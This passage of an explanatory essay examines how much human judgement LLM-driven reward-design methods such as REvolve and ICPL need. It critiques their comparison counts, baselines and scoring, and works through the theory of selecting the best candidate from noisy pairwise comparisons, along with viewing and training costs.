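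In each round, 10 evaluators judged 20 pairs of videos each. That makes 200 judgements per round and 1,400 over seven rounds, or 12.5 for each of the 112 policies. Hazra and colleagues paid the evaluators, who were volunteers.

The scores had levelled off by the fifth round, so the last two rounds used 400 judgements and 32 training runs for almost no improvement. Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, but stopping the search when its best candidates no longer improved would have saved more than a quarter of the labour.

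In their conference slides, Hazra and colleagues describe the human involvement as minimal, arguing that a reward model would need far more data. In an appendix to the paper, they estimate how much by pointing to Kinetics, a collection of short YouTube clips for training networks to recognise what people are doing. They put its size at about 650,000 clips, which makes 1,400 judgements look like very few.

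For this comparison, Hazra and colleagues cite *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017), but Kinetics had 240,000 training videos in that paper. The figure of about 650,000 comes from a later, larger version of the dataset, which *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) describes.

A more serious problem is that Kinetics has nothing to do with preferences. Carreira and Zisserman trained networks to tell apart 400 human actions, such as hugging or playing a particular wind instrument, in clips of real people filmed in many different places. A reward model for driving has to predict which of two drives people prefer, in a single simulator, where it could also read the car's speed and position directly. The size of Kinetics is therefore almost no guide to how much data the reward model needs.

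The number of comparisons used to train actual reward models is a better benchmark for REvolve's 1,400. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 to 5,500 per task, and close to 1,400 for the driving game Enduro.

A reward model would probably need more judgements for REvolve's driving task than for an Atari game, since the simulated city is much more complicated. Hazra and colleagues may therefore be right that their method needs fewer judgements than a reward model, but the margin is probably far smaller than the several-hundredfold difference that the Kinetics figure implies.

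Each judgement also takes more viewing in REvolve. Its evaluators compare two videos of 30 to 40 seconds, while Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds. When Christiano and colleagues varied the length of their clips, they found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. REvolve therefore seems to need less human effort if we count judgements than if we count the amount of video people watched. A direct test would train a reward model on the same driving task and measure how much video people had to watch for it to match REvolve's car, but Hazra and colleagues did not include a reward model among their baselines.

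## ICPL: picking the best and worst of six videos

In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) needs much less human feedback than REvolve, where people judged 200 pairs of videos per round and ticked boxes to explain their judgments. In each round of ICPL, one person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. A language model then uses the two picks as examples when it writes the next six reward functions. The name refers to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. Yu and colleagues released the first version of the paper in October 2024 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

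Because people leave no comments in ICPL, it also tests whether choices between videos can guide a search on their own, which REvolve's experiments did not test.

### One round of the search

The user supplies a description of the task and of the simulator, much as in Eureka. Each round then has four steps.

1. The language model writes six reward functions. If some of them don't run, it writes replacements until six do.
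2. The program trains a policy on each one and makes a video of it.
3. A person picks the best video, and then the worst of the other five.
4. The program builds the next prompt from these two reward functions and a history of earlier winners.

After five rounds, the person looks at the five winners again and picks the best one.

The prompt contains the code of both reward functions and the values that each of their components took during training. It presents them as a good and a bad example, with an instruction to modify the good one and not to build on the bad one's code. The history contains the component values from training for every earlier winner, and a second language model's description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's.

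ICPL's prompt identifies the candidates the human picked as best and worst but, unlike Eureka's, contains no measure of success. The language model has to infer the reasons for those choices from the code and the training values.

Yu and colleagues list the winning reward functions from one search, in which a program made the picks and the task was to make a humanoid run. The first winner weighted speed at 0.5, staying near a target speed at 0.25 and gentle actions at 0.25. The weight on speed rose to 0.8 by the fourth round, and the fifth winner added a term for staying upright. Over the five rounds, the winner's score on the metric rose from 5.80 to 8.23.

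### Counting the comparisons

To find the best of K videos, a person can compare the first two, keep the better one, compare it with the third, and so on, which takes K − 1 comparisons. Finding the worst of the remaining K − 1 videos takes K − 2 more. With N rounds, there are also N winners to choose from at the end, which takes N − 1. The total is

Q = N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1

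With six candidates, each round takes 5 + 4 = 9 comparisons. Five rounds take 45, and the final choice takes 4, for a total of 49.

ICPL uses about 1.6 comparisons per candidate, against 12.5 in REvolve. It needs fewer because a labeller picks only the best and worst videos instead of rating every candidate, and because that one person's choice is final. In REvolve, later votes can correct a mistaken vote.

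In each round of Yu and colleagues' trials, volunteers watched all six videos and typed in the numbers of the best and the worst. They made ten picks over five rounds and one more at the end. Converting these eleven picks into 49 pairwise comparisons lets us compare ICPL with methods that train a reward model.

### Three methods that train a reward model

Yu and colleagues chose three such methods, all of which collect comparisons while the agent is learning. The first, PrefPPO, is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses a more recent training algorithm called PPO. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences.

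The second, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), gets more out of each comparison. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so the first clips are hard to judge and people's answers do little to improve the reward model. PEBBLE therefore starts by rewarding the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that its behaviour is more varied by the time people see any clips. It also stores everything the agent has done and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old experience.

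*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways of getting more training data without asking people for more comparisons. When the reward model predicts with high confidence (at least 99% in the experiments) which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer, SURF treats the prediction as if it were a person's answer. It also cuts shorter pieces out of clips that people have compared, on the assumption that someone who prefers one clip would usually prefer a piece of it to a piece of the other.

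In their original experiments, these methods did not always need thousands of comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues also acted as the human trainers for some new behaviours, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons of one-second clips. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 comparisons for a backflip. ICPL uses almost exactly 50 for a whole search.

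### Results with stand-in preferences

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL on the nine standard tasks from the Eureka experiments, with a program making the choices instead of a person. For ICPL, the program picked the candidates with the highest and lowest scores on the task's fitness metric. For the other three methods, it compared two recordings by their total reward under the expert-written function, which is more detailed than the metric. The language model never received the metric or its values.

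Two of the tasks, balancing a pole and keeping a ball on a table, were so easy that every method got the maximum score with 49 comparisons. The table shows Yu and colleagues' results for the other seven. The first four columns give the highest score among PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF at each number of comparisons.

| | Reward model, 49 | Reward model, 150 | Reward model, 1,500 | Reward model, 15,000 | ICPL, 49 | Eureka, with metric |
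|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Following commands | −1.34 | −1.38 | −1.21 | −0.73 | −0.01 | −0.00 |
| Running ant | 5.99 | 7.88 | 9.36 | 8.54 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Running humanoid | 3.67 | 4.31 | 4.08 | 6.16 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow hand | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
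| Allegro hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Higher is better in every row. The scores for the first two tasks are negated errors, so a perfect score is 0. The cabinet score is the share of attempts that succeed, and the score for each of the two robot hands is the number of consecutive target orientations it reaches.

ICPL did better than all three methods on all seven tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. It did about as well as Eureka, which Yu and colleagues changed to produce six working candidates per round so that both searches were the same size.

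ICPL's match with Eureka is less surprising given that the stand-in chose ICPL's winners with the same metric that Eureka uses. The main difference was that Eureka's language model could also read the metric's values. Leaving them out had no clear effect, which agrees with *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The comparison therefore suggests that a language model can work from picks alone if the picks are right, but it did not measure how often people's picks would be right.

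### Where "30 times fewer" comes from

Yu and colleagues write that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the reward-model methods for equal or better performance. The figure is probably 1,500 divided by 49, which is 30.6. Using 15,000 instead gives 306. Neither ratio measures how many times more comparisons a reward model needs to match ICPL, because on the seven harder tasks no reward model ever matched it.

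More comparisons often made little difference. On the Shadow hand, PEBBLE scored between 0.25 and 0.27 at all four budgets. On the cabinet task, PrefPPO scored 0.32 with 1,500 comparisons and only 0.04 with 15,000. If 300 times as many error-free answers don't improve the result, a shortage of answers is probably not the main problem, and expressing the gap as a number of comparisons saved makes little sense.

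Part of the problem may be how Yu and colleagues adapted the methods. The originals compare clips of equal length, but attempts at these tasks end at different times, so they used whole recordings. For the same reason, they left out SURF's cropping, one of its two additions to PEBBLE. They also kept the simulator's default settings for the underlying training algorithms, whereas Lee and colleagues, in the benchmark paper, tuned PrefPPO and PEBBLE separately for each task. The comparison doesn't include agents trained directly on the expert-written reward, which would have shown whether these setups could solve the tasks at all.

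The scoring also favours ICPL. Each ICPL search trains 30 policies and is scored by the best one. Yu and colleagues ran five searches per task and reported the highest score, so each reported ICPL score comes from the best of 150 policies. A reward-model method produces one policy per run, so its reported score comes from the best of five. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the score "intentionally reflects the strongest candidate", but say ICPL is still ahead when they average over the repeated searches.

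Choosing the best of 30 within a search is a fair part of the method, since the 49 comparisons are used to make that choice, but it takes training time. For the humanoid, an ICPL search took 16.4 hours, about the same as PEBBLE with 1,500 comparisons (16.6 hours), while PrefPPO took 2.2. PrefPPO could have run seven times during one ICPL search, but its best run would probably still have scored lower, given its score of 1.3 against ICPL's 9.2.

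Finally, the stand-in never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark partly because they considered such perfect answers unrealistic. When they simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, PrefPPO and PEBBLE often did poorly. Human error would therefore hurt the reward models too, so the perfect answers don't clearly favour either method. Yu and colleagues tested ICPL with real people but not the reward-model methods, so nobody knows the ratio outside the simulation.

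### How much the language model already knew

A reward model starts with no information about the task and learns only from the comparisons. GPT-4, which wrote the reward functions in the simulation, had access to the simulator's variables and already had information about what running or opening a cabinet involves. Yu and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 could do with this information alone by having it write 30 reward functions without feedback and taking the best one.

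Finding the best of 30 candidates takes 29 comparisons. On six of the seven harder tasks, the best candidate generated without feedback outscored every reward model at every budget. On the seventh, the running ant, it scored 9.35 against PEBBLE's best of 9.36. Most of ICPL's advantage over the reward models therefore has little to do with learning from preferences. For the humanoid, the best reward model scored 6.16, the best candidate without feedback 8.31, and ICPL 9.23, so about 70% of ICPL's lead was achieved without any feedback.

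The rest is the effect of the feedback. It raised the score most on the Shadow hand, from 9.48 to 13.23, and on the ant, from 9.35 to 12.04. The cabinet task had no room for improvement. These differences are suggestive but not conclusive, because they are only moderately larger than the variation between repeated searches, which had a standard deviation of about 2 on both the hand and the ant.

Yu and colleagues take the gain as evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing reward functions from its training data. The gain does suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation, but GPT-4 may well have seen these public benchmarks in training, and some of its knowledge of the tasks could have come from them.

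Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Two of the versions they tested differ only in whether the prompt includes the worst candidate. Including it lowered the score on four of the seven harder tasks and raised it on three, with the largest gain on the cabinet task, from 0.51 to 1.00. These mixed results leave it unclear whether picking the worst video helps, even though that choice accounts for 20 of the 49 comparisons.

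### Trials with people

For the human trials, Yu and colleagues recruited seven volunteers through posters on campus. All were students aged 19 to 30, and none had worked with these tasks before. Five of them each ran five searches on tasks from the simulation, and the other two worked on a new jumping task. A search took two to three days because the volunteers waited several hours for training to finish before judging the next six videos.

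The trials covered five of the nine tasks. Yu and colleagues left out three because the language model could solve them without feedback. They left out the robot that follows commands because people could not judge it from video. The results on the remaining five were:

| | No feedback | Stand-in picks | Human picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Running ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
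| Running humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4% over no feedback with human picks and 27.4% with stand-in picks, though the five human gains they list average 18.0%. Much of the gain comes from the quadcopter, which has to hover near a fixed point. Its error was already small, so reducing it from 0.041 to 0.018 counts as a 55% gain, even though scores varied across repeated searches by more than ten times that difference. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is about 9% with people and 21% with the stand-in. On two tasks, the humanoid and the Allegro hand, people's picks improved the result by only about 1%.

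Two details of the setup make even these gains uncertain. The human trials used GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback come from the simulation, which used the older GPT-4, so some of the improvement may be due to the newer model. On the other hand, the volunteers chose the final policy of each search by eye, while the other two columns show the candidate that scored best on the metric, so the human picks are at a disadvantage.

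People's choices alone can therefore guide a search, but for most of these tasks there is only weak evidence that they improve on what the language model produces unaided. These tasks also already have metrics, and watching a video is a poor way to measure speed.

One humanoid search shows how hard it can be to pick the best video. In the first round, the six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94 on the metric, which the volunteer couldn't see. The volunteer rejected the two that mostly spun around and correctly judged two others to be slow. That left the policies with 4.52 and 5.94. They ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the slower one. In the fourth round, the volunteer again picked the second best, which scored 6.36 against 6.81. The search still improved, and the last policy picked scored 6.98. A wrong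 pick does little harm if it is nearly as good as the right one, because the language model still has a reasonable reward function to revise.

The reward functions from this search also contain a mistake that the volunteers could not see, because they chose only from videos. Yu and colleagues describe one term as a penalty on the humanoid for using a lot of force, but the code subtracts exp(−force / c) from the total, where c is a constant. This quantity is largest when the force is small, so the term penalises using little force. The terms for extreme joint angles and large actions have the same error. All three errors were still there in the fifth round, although anyone who read the code could have fixed them. They did little harm, because each term changes the reward by at most 0.02 per step and the speed term is much larger.

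Yu and colleagues suggest letting people explain their choices in writing, which might help the language model work out what to change. REvolve's tick boxes already let people give some of this explanation.

### Teaching a humanoid to jump

The jumping task is a better test of human judgement because it has no adequate metric. The search ran for six rounds, which raises the count to 59 comparisons. The leg-lift jump would pass a simple check that the humanoid leaves the ground, but Yu and colleagues report that candidates of this kind improved little in later rounds.

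In the successful trial described in the paper, the volunteer passed over a leg-lift jump in the first round and picked a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Selecting by the simple check would have discarded the candidate that led to this jump. Choices like this may also have helped REvolve's searches with human feedback.

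For the jump, the reward code changed less than the behaviour did. The winning reward function had the same four terms from the first round to the fifth, for upward movement, sideways drift, the force on the legs and the position of the leg joints. The revisions mostly adjusted the constants that set how sharply each term responds. Yu and colleagues write in the journal version that preference feedback is "reshaping the reward specification toward a richer objective". That description fits the simulated running example, which gained a term for staying upright, but not the jump, where much of the improvement may have come from choosing among policies that happened to learn different movements.

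Yu and colleagues recruited 20 more volunteers and showed them two videos in random order. One showed ICPL's jump, and the other showed the best jump the language model had produced without feedback, which a person had picked from five sets of 36 candidates. Seventeen of the 20 preferred ICPL's jump and three preferred the other. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time.

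This test was better controlled than Eureka's trial with written remarks. Both humanoids came from the same task description, and a person had selected both, so neither a clearer instruction nor human selection alone can explain the difference. However, all 20 volunteers judged the same single result from each method. They clearly preferred ICPL's jump, but showing that ICPL reliably produces better jumps would require votes on results from several independent searches.

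## How the number of human comparisons grows with the number of candidates

REvolve uses 12.5 human comparisons per candidate and ICPL uses 1.6. The number depends on how much of the ranking a search needs and how many votes it collects to guard against mistakes.

### If nobody makes a mistake

Suppose people always answer correctly and their preferences are consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

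As in the count for ICPL, finding the best of n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst as well takes another n − 2, for a total of 2n − 3. No method can guarantee finding the best with fewer than n − 1 comparisons, because every other candidate must lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

When n is even, it is more efficient to look for both by first splitting the candidates into pairs, which takes n/2 comparisons. The best candidate must be one of the n/2 winners, so finding it takes n/2 − 1 more. The worst must be one of the losers, which takes another n/2 − 1. The total is

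n/2 + (n/2 − 1) + (n/2 − 1) = 3n/2 − 2

and this is the smallest number that always suffices. For six videos it is 7 instead of 9, which would reduce the count for an ICPL search from 49 to 39. The volunteer would still have to watch all six videos, though, so most of the saving is on paper.

A full ranking takes more comparisons. There are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain. The worst case therefore requires at least log₂(n!) comparisons, and good sorting methods come close to this. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2.

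| Candidates | Best only | Best and worst, simple method | Best and worst, optimal | Full ranking, at least | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 29 | 22 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 99 | 197 | 148 | 525 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,997 | 1,498 | 8,530 | 499,500 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of comparisons needed to find the best one by about 10, the minimum needed for a full ranking by about 16, and the number of possible pairs by about 101.

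If every judgement is correct, finding the best of REvolve's 112 candidates takes at least 111 comparisons, and ranking them all takes at least 606. Comparing every pair takes 6,216. REvolve used 1,400 judgements, which is more than twice the minimum for a full ranking but less than a quarter of the number needed to compare every pair.

### Several rounds

A search that repeats the same judging procedure in every round pays for it every time. Picking the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so five rounds take 75, plus 4 to choose between the five winners. The total of 79 is the same as for finding the best of 80 candidates in one batch. In general, with N rounds of K candidates,

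N(K − 1) + (N − 1) = NK − 1

so only the total number of candidates matters, not how the search divides them.

Comparing every pair takes 3,160 comparisons for a single batch of 80 candidates, but only 600 for five rounds of 16. The second total is lower because it excludes comparisons between candidates from different rounds. REvolve needs those comparisons to put old and new reward functions on one scale.

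If people have to watch every candidate, the number of comparisons grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates. Each comparison shows two videos, so showing all n candidates takes at least n/2 comparisons. Hazra and colleagues point out that their rating system reuses preferences from earlier rounds and so needs little new data in each round. This helps with older candidates, but a new reward function produces a policy that nobody has seen, and its starting rating of 1500 doesn't reflect how well it drives. People can avoid watching every candidate only if some are rejected first by another method, such as a fitness metric or a prediction of what people would choose.

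The benefit of more candidates grows much more slowly than the labour. If candidate quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times the labour and improves the winner by about 0.7 standard deviations. A larger search also produces harder comparisons, because the top candidates are closer together. The average gap between the best and the runner-up falls from 0.48 standard deviations among 16 candidates to 0.36 among 100.

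### How often people are wrong

People often disagree about which of two rollouts is better. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues found that people comparing racing agents agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. This agreement rate is different from accuracy, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each person gives it with the same probability p on every pair, and that people make their mistakes independently. The probability that two people agree is then

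p² + (1 − p)² = 0.785

The solution above one half is p = 0.878, so each person is right about 88% of the time. If three people vote, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.96

and with five voters this rises to about 98.5%. Under these assumptions, repeated votes are a cheap way to get reliable answers.

The least realistic assumption is that every pair is equally easy. Suppose instead that half the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right. For overall agreement to remain 78.5%, people must agree on only 57% of the other half, so on those pairs each person is right about 69% of the time and a majority of three 77%. Averaged over all pairs, a single person is then right 84% of the time and a majority of three 88%, compared with 88% and 96% if every pair is equally easy. We cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which case holds.

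The number of votes needed rises quickly as the two videos get closer in popularity. If 60% of people prefer the better video, it takes about 65 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If only 55% do, it takes about 270. If people are evenly split, no number of votes will settle which video is better, but the choice then hardly matters.

The mistakes may not be independent either. In the ICPL trial where two humanoids ran in slightly different directions, the volunteer misjudged which was faster. Other people watching the same videos might well have made the same mistake, so their votes would have helped less than the formula suggests. If people disagree because they like different styles of driving, there is no single right answer, and the majority vote of three people depends mostly on which three voted.

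### Finding the best from unreliable answers

Small error rates add up over the many comparisons in a search. Suppose 16 candidates play a knockout tournament, with one vote per match and voters who are right 87.8% of the time. The best candidate has to win four matches in a row, which has probability 0.878⁴, or 59%. With 1,024 candidates, it has to win ten, and the probability falls to 27%.

The order of the comparisons also affects reliability. Keeping the current winner and comparing it with the next video takes 15 comparisons for 16 candidates, the same as a knockout. But if the best candidate comes early, it has to win up to 15 times in a row. Averaged over all starting positions, the best candidate survives only 39% of the time, so the knockout is more reliable.

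An obvious remedy is to repeat every comparison and take the majority. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how many votes this requires. If the search makes about N comparisons and may fail with probability at most Q, it is enough for each majority result to be wrong with probability at most Q/N. The number of votes per comparison is then proportional to log(N/Q), so the total number of votes is proportional to N log(N/Q), which grows slightly faster than the number of candidates.

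They then showed that finding the best does not need the extra growth. Their method is a knockout with one vote per match in the first stage, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Most matches take place early, when votes are cheap, and the few late matches, which decide between the survivors, get many votes. The total stays below three votes per candidate, because

N/2 × 1 + N/4 × 3 + N/8 × 5 + … = 3N

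This table compares the methods for voters who are right 87.8% of the time:

| | 16 candidates: comparisons | Chance that the best wins | 1,024 candidates: comparisons | Chance that the best wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per match | 15 | 59% | 1,023 | 27% |
| Three votes per match | 45 | 85% | 3,069 | 66% |
| One, three, five, … votes | 37 | 82% | 3,049 | 82% |

With 16 candidates, giving later matches more votes makes little difference. With 1,024, it works clearly better than giving every match three votes, and uses slightly fewer comparisons. Multiplying the votes in every match by a factor proportional to log(1/Q) reduces the risk of failure to any chosen Q, so the total number of comparisons for N candidates is proportional to N log(1/Q).

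A full ranking does not allow the same saving. Feige and colleagues proved that sorting with unreliable answers takes a number of comparisons proportional to N log(N/Q), and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A reward search that only needs a good parent for the next round should therefore not use comparisons to rank every candidate reliably. REvolve's selection uses ratings for many candidates, but approximate ratings are enough.

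These results assume that people pick the better candidate in every pair with at least some fixed probability above one half. Near-ties violate that assumption, and a large search is likely to have them among its best candidates.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

In research on dueling bandits, some pairs can be harder to compare than others. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which a gambler has to try out to learn which pays best. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains the dueling version, in which an algorithm sees only which of two options someone prefers, not a payout. The algorithm picks a pair, gets an answer and uses it to decide which pair to show next.

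The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner, the candidate that would beat every other candidate in more than half of an unlimited number of votes. Let Δᵢ be the winner's margin over candidate i, which is the probability that it wins a single vote minus one half. A known method finds the winner, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

log(1/δ) × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + …)

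with one term for each rival. For example, suppose that a winner gets 88% of the votes against 14 rivals and 55% against the last one. Each of the 14 contributes about 7 to the sum, while the near-tie contributes 1/0.05² = 400, or about 80% of the total. A single rival can therefore take up most of the labour.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, showed that far fewer comparisons are sometimes enough. Suppose that A is the winner and barely beats B, but C beats B easily. Comparing B with C is enough to rule out B, so there is no need to settle the close contest between A and B. Their algorithm looks for such strong opponents, and they proved that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Finding these opponents also takes comparisons, and can take many if only a few of the many candidates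 clearly beat B.

This shortcut would not help if people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings. In that model, the strongest candidate beats every rival by a wider margin than any other candidate does, so C could not beat B more clearly than A does. Real preferences may not fit the model that well. They may even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case there may be no Condorcet winner. Yu and colleagues mention that their error-free stand-in for human judges leaves out circular preferences, among other difficulties.

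It is usually better to settle for a candidate that is nearly the best. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) points out that methods for finding the exact best need arbitrarily many comparisons as the preference between two candidates approaches 50%. It therefore aims for a candidate that no rival would beat with probability above one half plus ε. A modified knockout finds one, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of comparisons proportional to

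(n/ε²) × (1 + log(1/δ))

which is again linear in n. Halving ε quadruples the cost. The result assumes that candidates have an underlying order and that margins behave sensibly along it, which rules out circular preferences. Ranking all candidates to a similar accuracy adds a factor slightly larger than log n.

Active ranking applies the same idea to the whole list, choosing each comparison based on the answers so far. Some of these methods do not assume an underlying order. They rank candidates by how many rivals each one beats, or by its average chance of beating a random rival. This avoids the problem of circular preferences, but the result depends on which other candidates are in the search. Ten poor reward functions that all fail in the same way could raise the average of a policy that merely avoids that failure.

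In reward design, a near-best candidate is probably the right target, as the second-best picks in ICPL's humanoid search suggest. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of searches guided by human judgement, cites simulations in which realistic fluctuations in people's ratings had little effect on an evolutionary search. The final choice should get more votes than the earlier ones because no later round can correct it.

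### Hours of viewing and hours of training

REvolve's videos last 30 to 40 seconds, so watching both videos in a pair, one after the other, takes about 70 seconds. At that rate,

1,400 × 70 seconds ≈ 27 hours

for a whole search. Ten evaluators shared the work in each round, so each spent about 23 minutes watching 20 pairs. This leaves out the time for ticking boxes, explaining the task and finding the evaluators. Showing the two videos side by side would roughly halve the viewing time.

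Training took far more machine time. In the driving task, each round used 16 GPUs for about 50 hours, so seven rounds took

7 × 16 × 50 = 5,600 GPU-hours

or roughly 200 GPU-hours for every hour of viewing. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and an hour of someone's time costs $25 (round figures for illustration), training costs $11,200 and viewing about $700. This supports the objection that training is the real bottleneck and that saving human comparisons hardly matters.

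The objection holds for REvolve's driving task, and it is also a fair reply to part of the argument for automatic judges. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues argue that human effort grows with the number of reward functions, but so does the amount of training. If people give each candidate a fixed number of votes, doubling the candidates doubles both the human effort and the training, so the ratio between them stays the same.

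The researchers' own search was small enough for people to have made the comparisons. They trained five agents in each of four rounds and compared all ten pairs within each round, or 40 pairs in total. Even at ten minutes per comparison, one person could have finished in under seven hours. A full training run takes about ten days on one data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The agents in the search trained for a fifth as long, so training all 20 probably took around 40 days of machine time. The search also still needed a person despite the automatic comparisons, because one of the researchers gave feedback on the best agent in every round.

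At 12.5 comparisons per candidate, judging costs more than training for any candidate that takes less than about three GPU-hours to train. People spend about 15 minutes watching each candidate at that rate, which costs roughly as much as three GPU-hours at the prices above. ICPL's humanoid search took 16.4 hours for 30 policies on a single GPU, or about 33 minutes each. At REvolve's rate of voting, judging these policies would have cost more than five times as much as training them.

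ICPL avoids this by requiring very little human input. Its 49 comparisons would involve 98 videos if a volunteer watched each pair separately. Instead, the volunteer can watch six videos and pick both the best and the worst from memory. This brings the total to 35 videos per search, including a second look at the five winners. Watching them would take about 20 minutes if they were as long as REvolve's. The number of comparisons therefore overstates the viewing time when people judge several videos as a group, although it may still reflect the mental effort involved.

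Human labour also becomes the larger cost if the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of candidates. Comparing every pair of candidates in REvolve's driving task would cost more than training once there were about 410 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, it would take 9,700 hours of viewing, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Finding the best of 1,000 with one vote per match would take 19 hours, and REvolve's 12.5 comparisons per candidate would take about 240 hours.

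Besides money, the number of people who can judge the task matters. A laboratory with enough GPUs can train 1,000 policies at the same time, and if anyone can judge the task, it can divide the viewing among many people. If only a few specialists can tell good behaviour from bad, their time may run out long before the computing budget does.

### Waiting for people

Waiting for people to be available can delay a search much more than the judging itself. The language model needs the winners of one round to write the next, so each round takes the training time, plus the wait for someone to be available, plus the time to judge.

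In REvolve's driving task, the seven rounds of training take 350 hours. If all ten evaluators start immediately, judging adds less than half an hour per round. If collecting their answers takes a day per round, it adds 168 hours, almost half the training time. Keeping the 16 GPUs reserved while waiting would waste about 2,700 GPU-hours, which at $2 each would cost about eight times as much as the evaluators' viewing time.

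The ICPL trials suggest that delays from waiting for people to respond are common. Yu and colleagues report that a full experiment took less than a day on one machine, but searches with volunteers took two to three days. The search was probably idle for at least half of that time until a volunteer came back, since the viewing would have taken minutes. An automatic judge could remove this delay even where it saves little labour.

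Methods that choose each comparison based on earlier answers can add delay, because evaluators have to wait for each other. The knockout limits this delay, since all matches in a stage can run at once and 16 candidates need only four stages. Feige and colleagues also found a method whose number of successive stages grows only with log(N/Q), even if each candidate appears in at most one comparison at a time, while the total number of comparisons stays proportional to N log(1/Q).

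Takagi describes attempts to use the computer productively while the user is deciding. A reward search could train revisions of several likely winners before people vote, then discard the revisions of candidates that lose. This would reduce waiting but waste some training, so it makes sense only when training takes little compute or the machines would otherwise be idle.

### Interactive evolution and tired users

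Researchers in interactive evolutionary computation, which is evolutionary search with a person in place of the fitness function, had already run into the limits of human judgement. Takagi surveyed about 250 papers in the field and traced it back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote a program in 1986 that drew insect-like figures. A few numbers served as genes and set the number and angles of a figure's branches. The user picked a figure, the program made mutated copies of it, and the user picked again.

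The artist Karl Sims applied the idea to equations that set the colour of every pixel in an image, and let exhibition visitors choose which images would produce the next generation. His installation *Galapagos* ran on 16 graphics workstations and a parallel computer, and it depended on choices by the people in the room. Others used the method for melodies, hearing aids and coffee. For coffee, three professional tasters guided the search for a blend of five kinds of bean that matched a target coffee.

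In many of these applications, the computer could produce new candidates much faster than people could judge them. Takagi calls human fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem and puts the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations. Screen space for images, or a person's memory for sounds, also limits the number of candidates per generation. Searches therefore stayed small. In one project, children chose among nine moving Lego robots and got interesting movements after five to seven generations. In *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, Wang and Takagi (2005) still described fatigue as the biggest technological hurdle.

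REvolve's and ICPL's searches are about the same size as these older ones, but at least for REvolve, the limit is training time rather than fatigue. An evaluator who watches 20 pairs and then has two days off is unlikely to get very tired. If training became much faster, fatigue could become the limit again.

Videos are especially tiring to judge because a person can look over 20 still images at a glance, but has to watch videos one at a time and remember the earlier ones. Takagi mentions an attempt to deal with this using a knockout tournament, which shows two moving images side by side and takes n − 1 comparisons for n candidates. The winner is fairly reliable, but the order of the rest is not, since a good candidate may lose to the eventual winner in the first match. A tournament would therefore suit a search like Eureka's, which revises only the winner, better than one like REvolve's,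 which needs ratings for many candidates.

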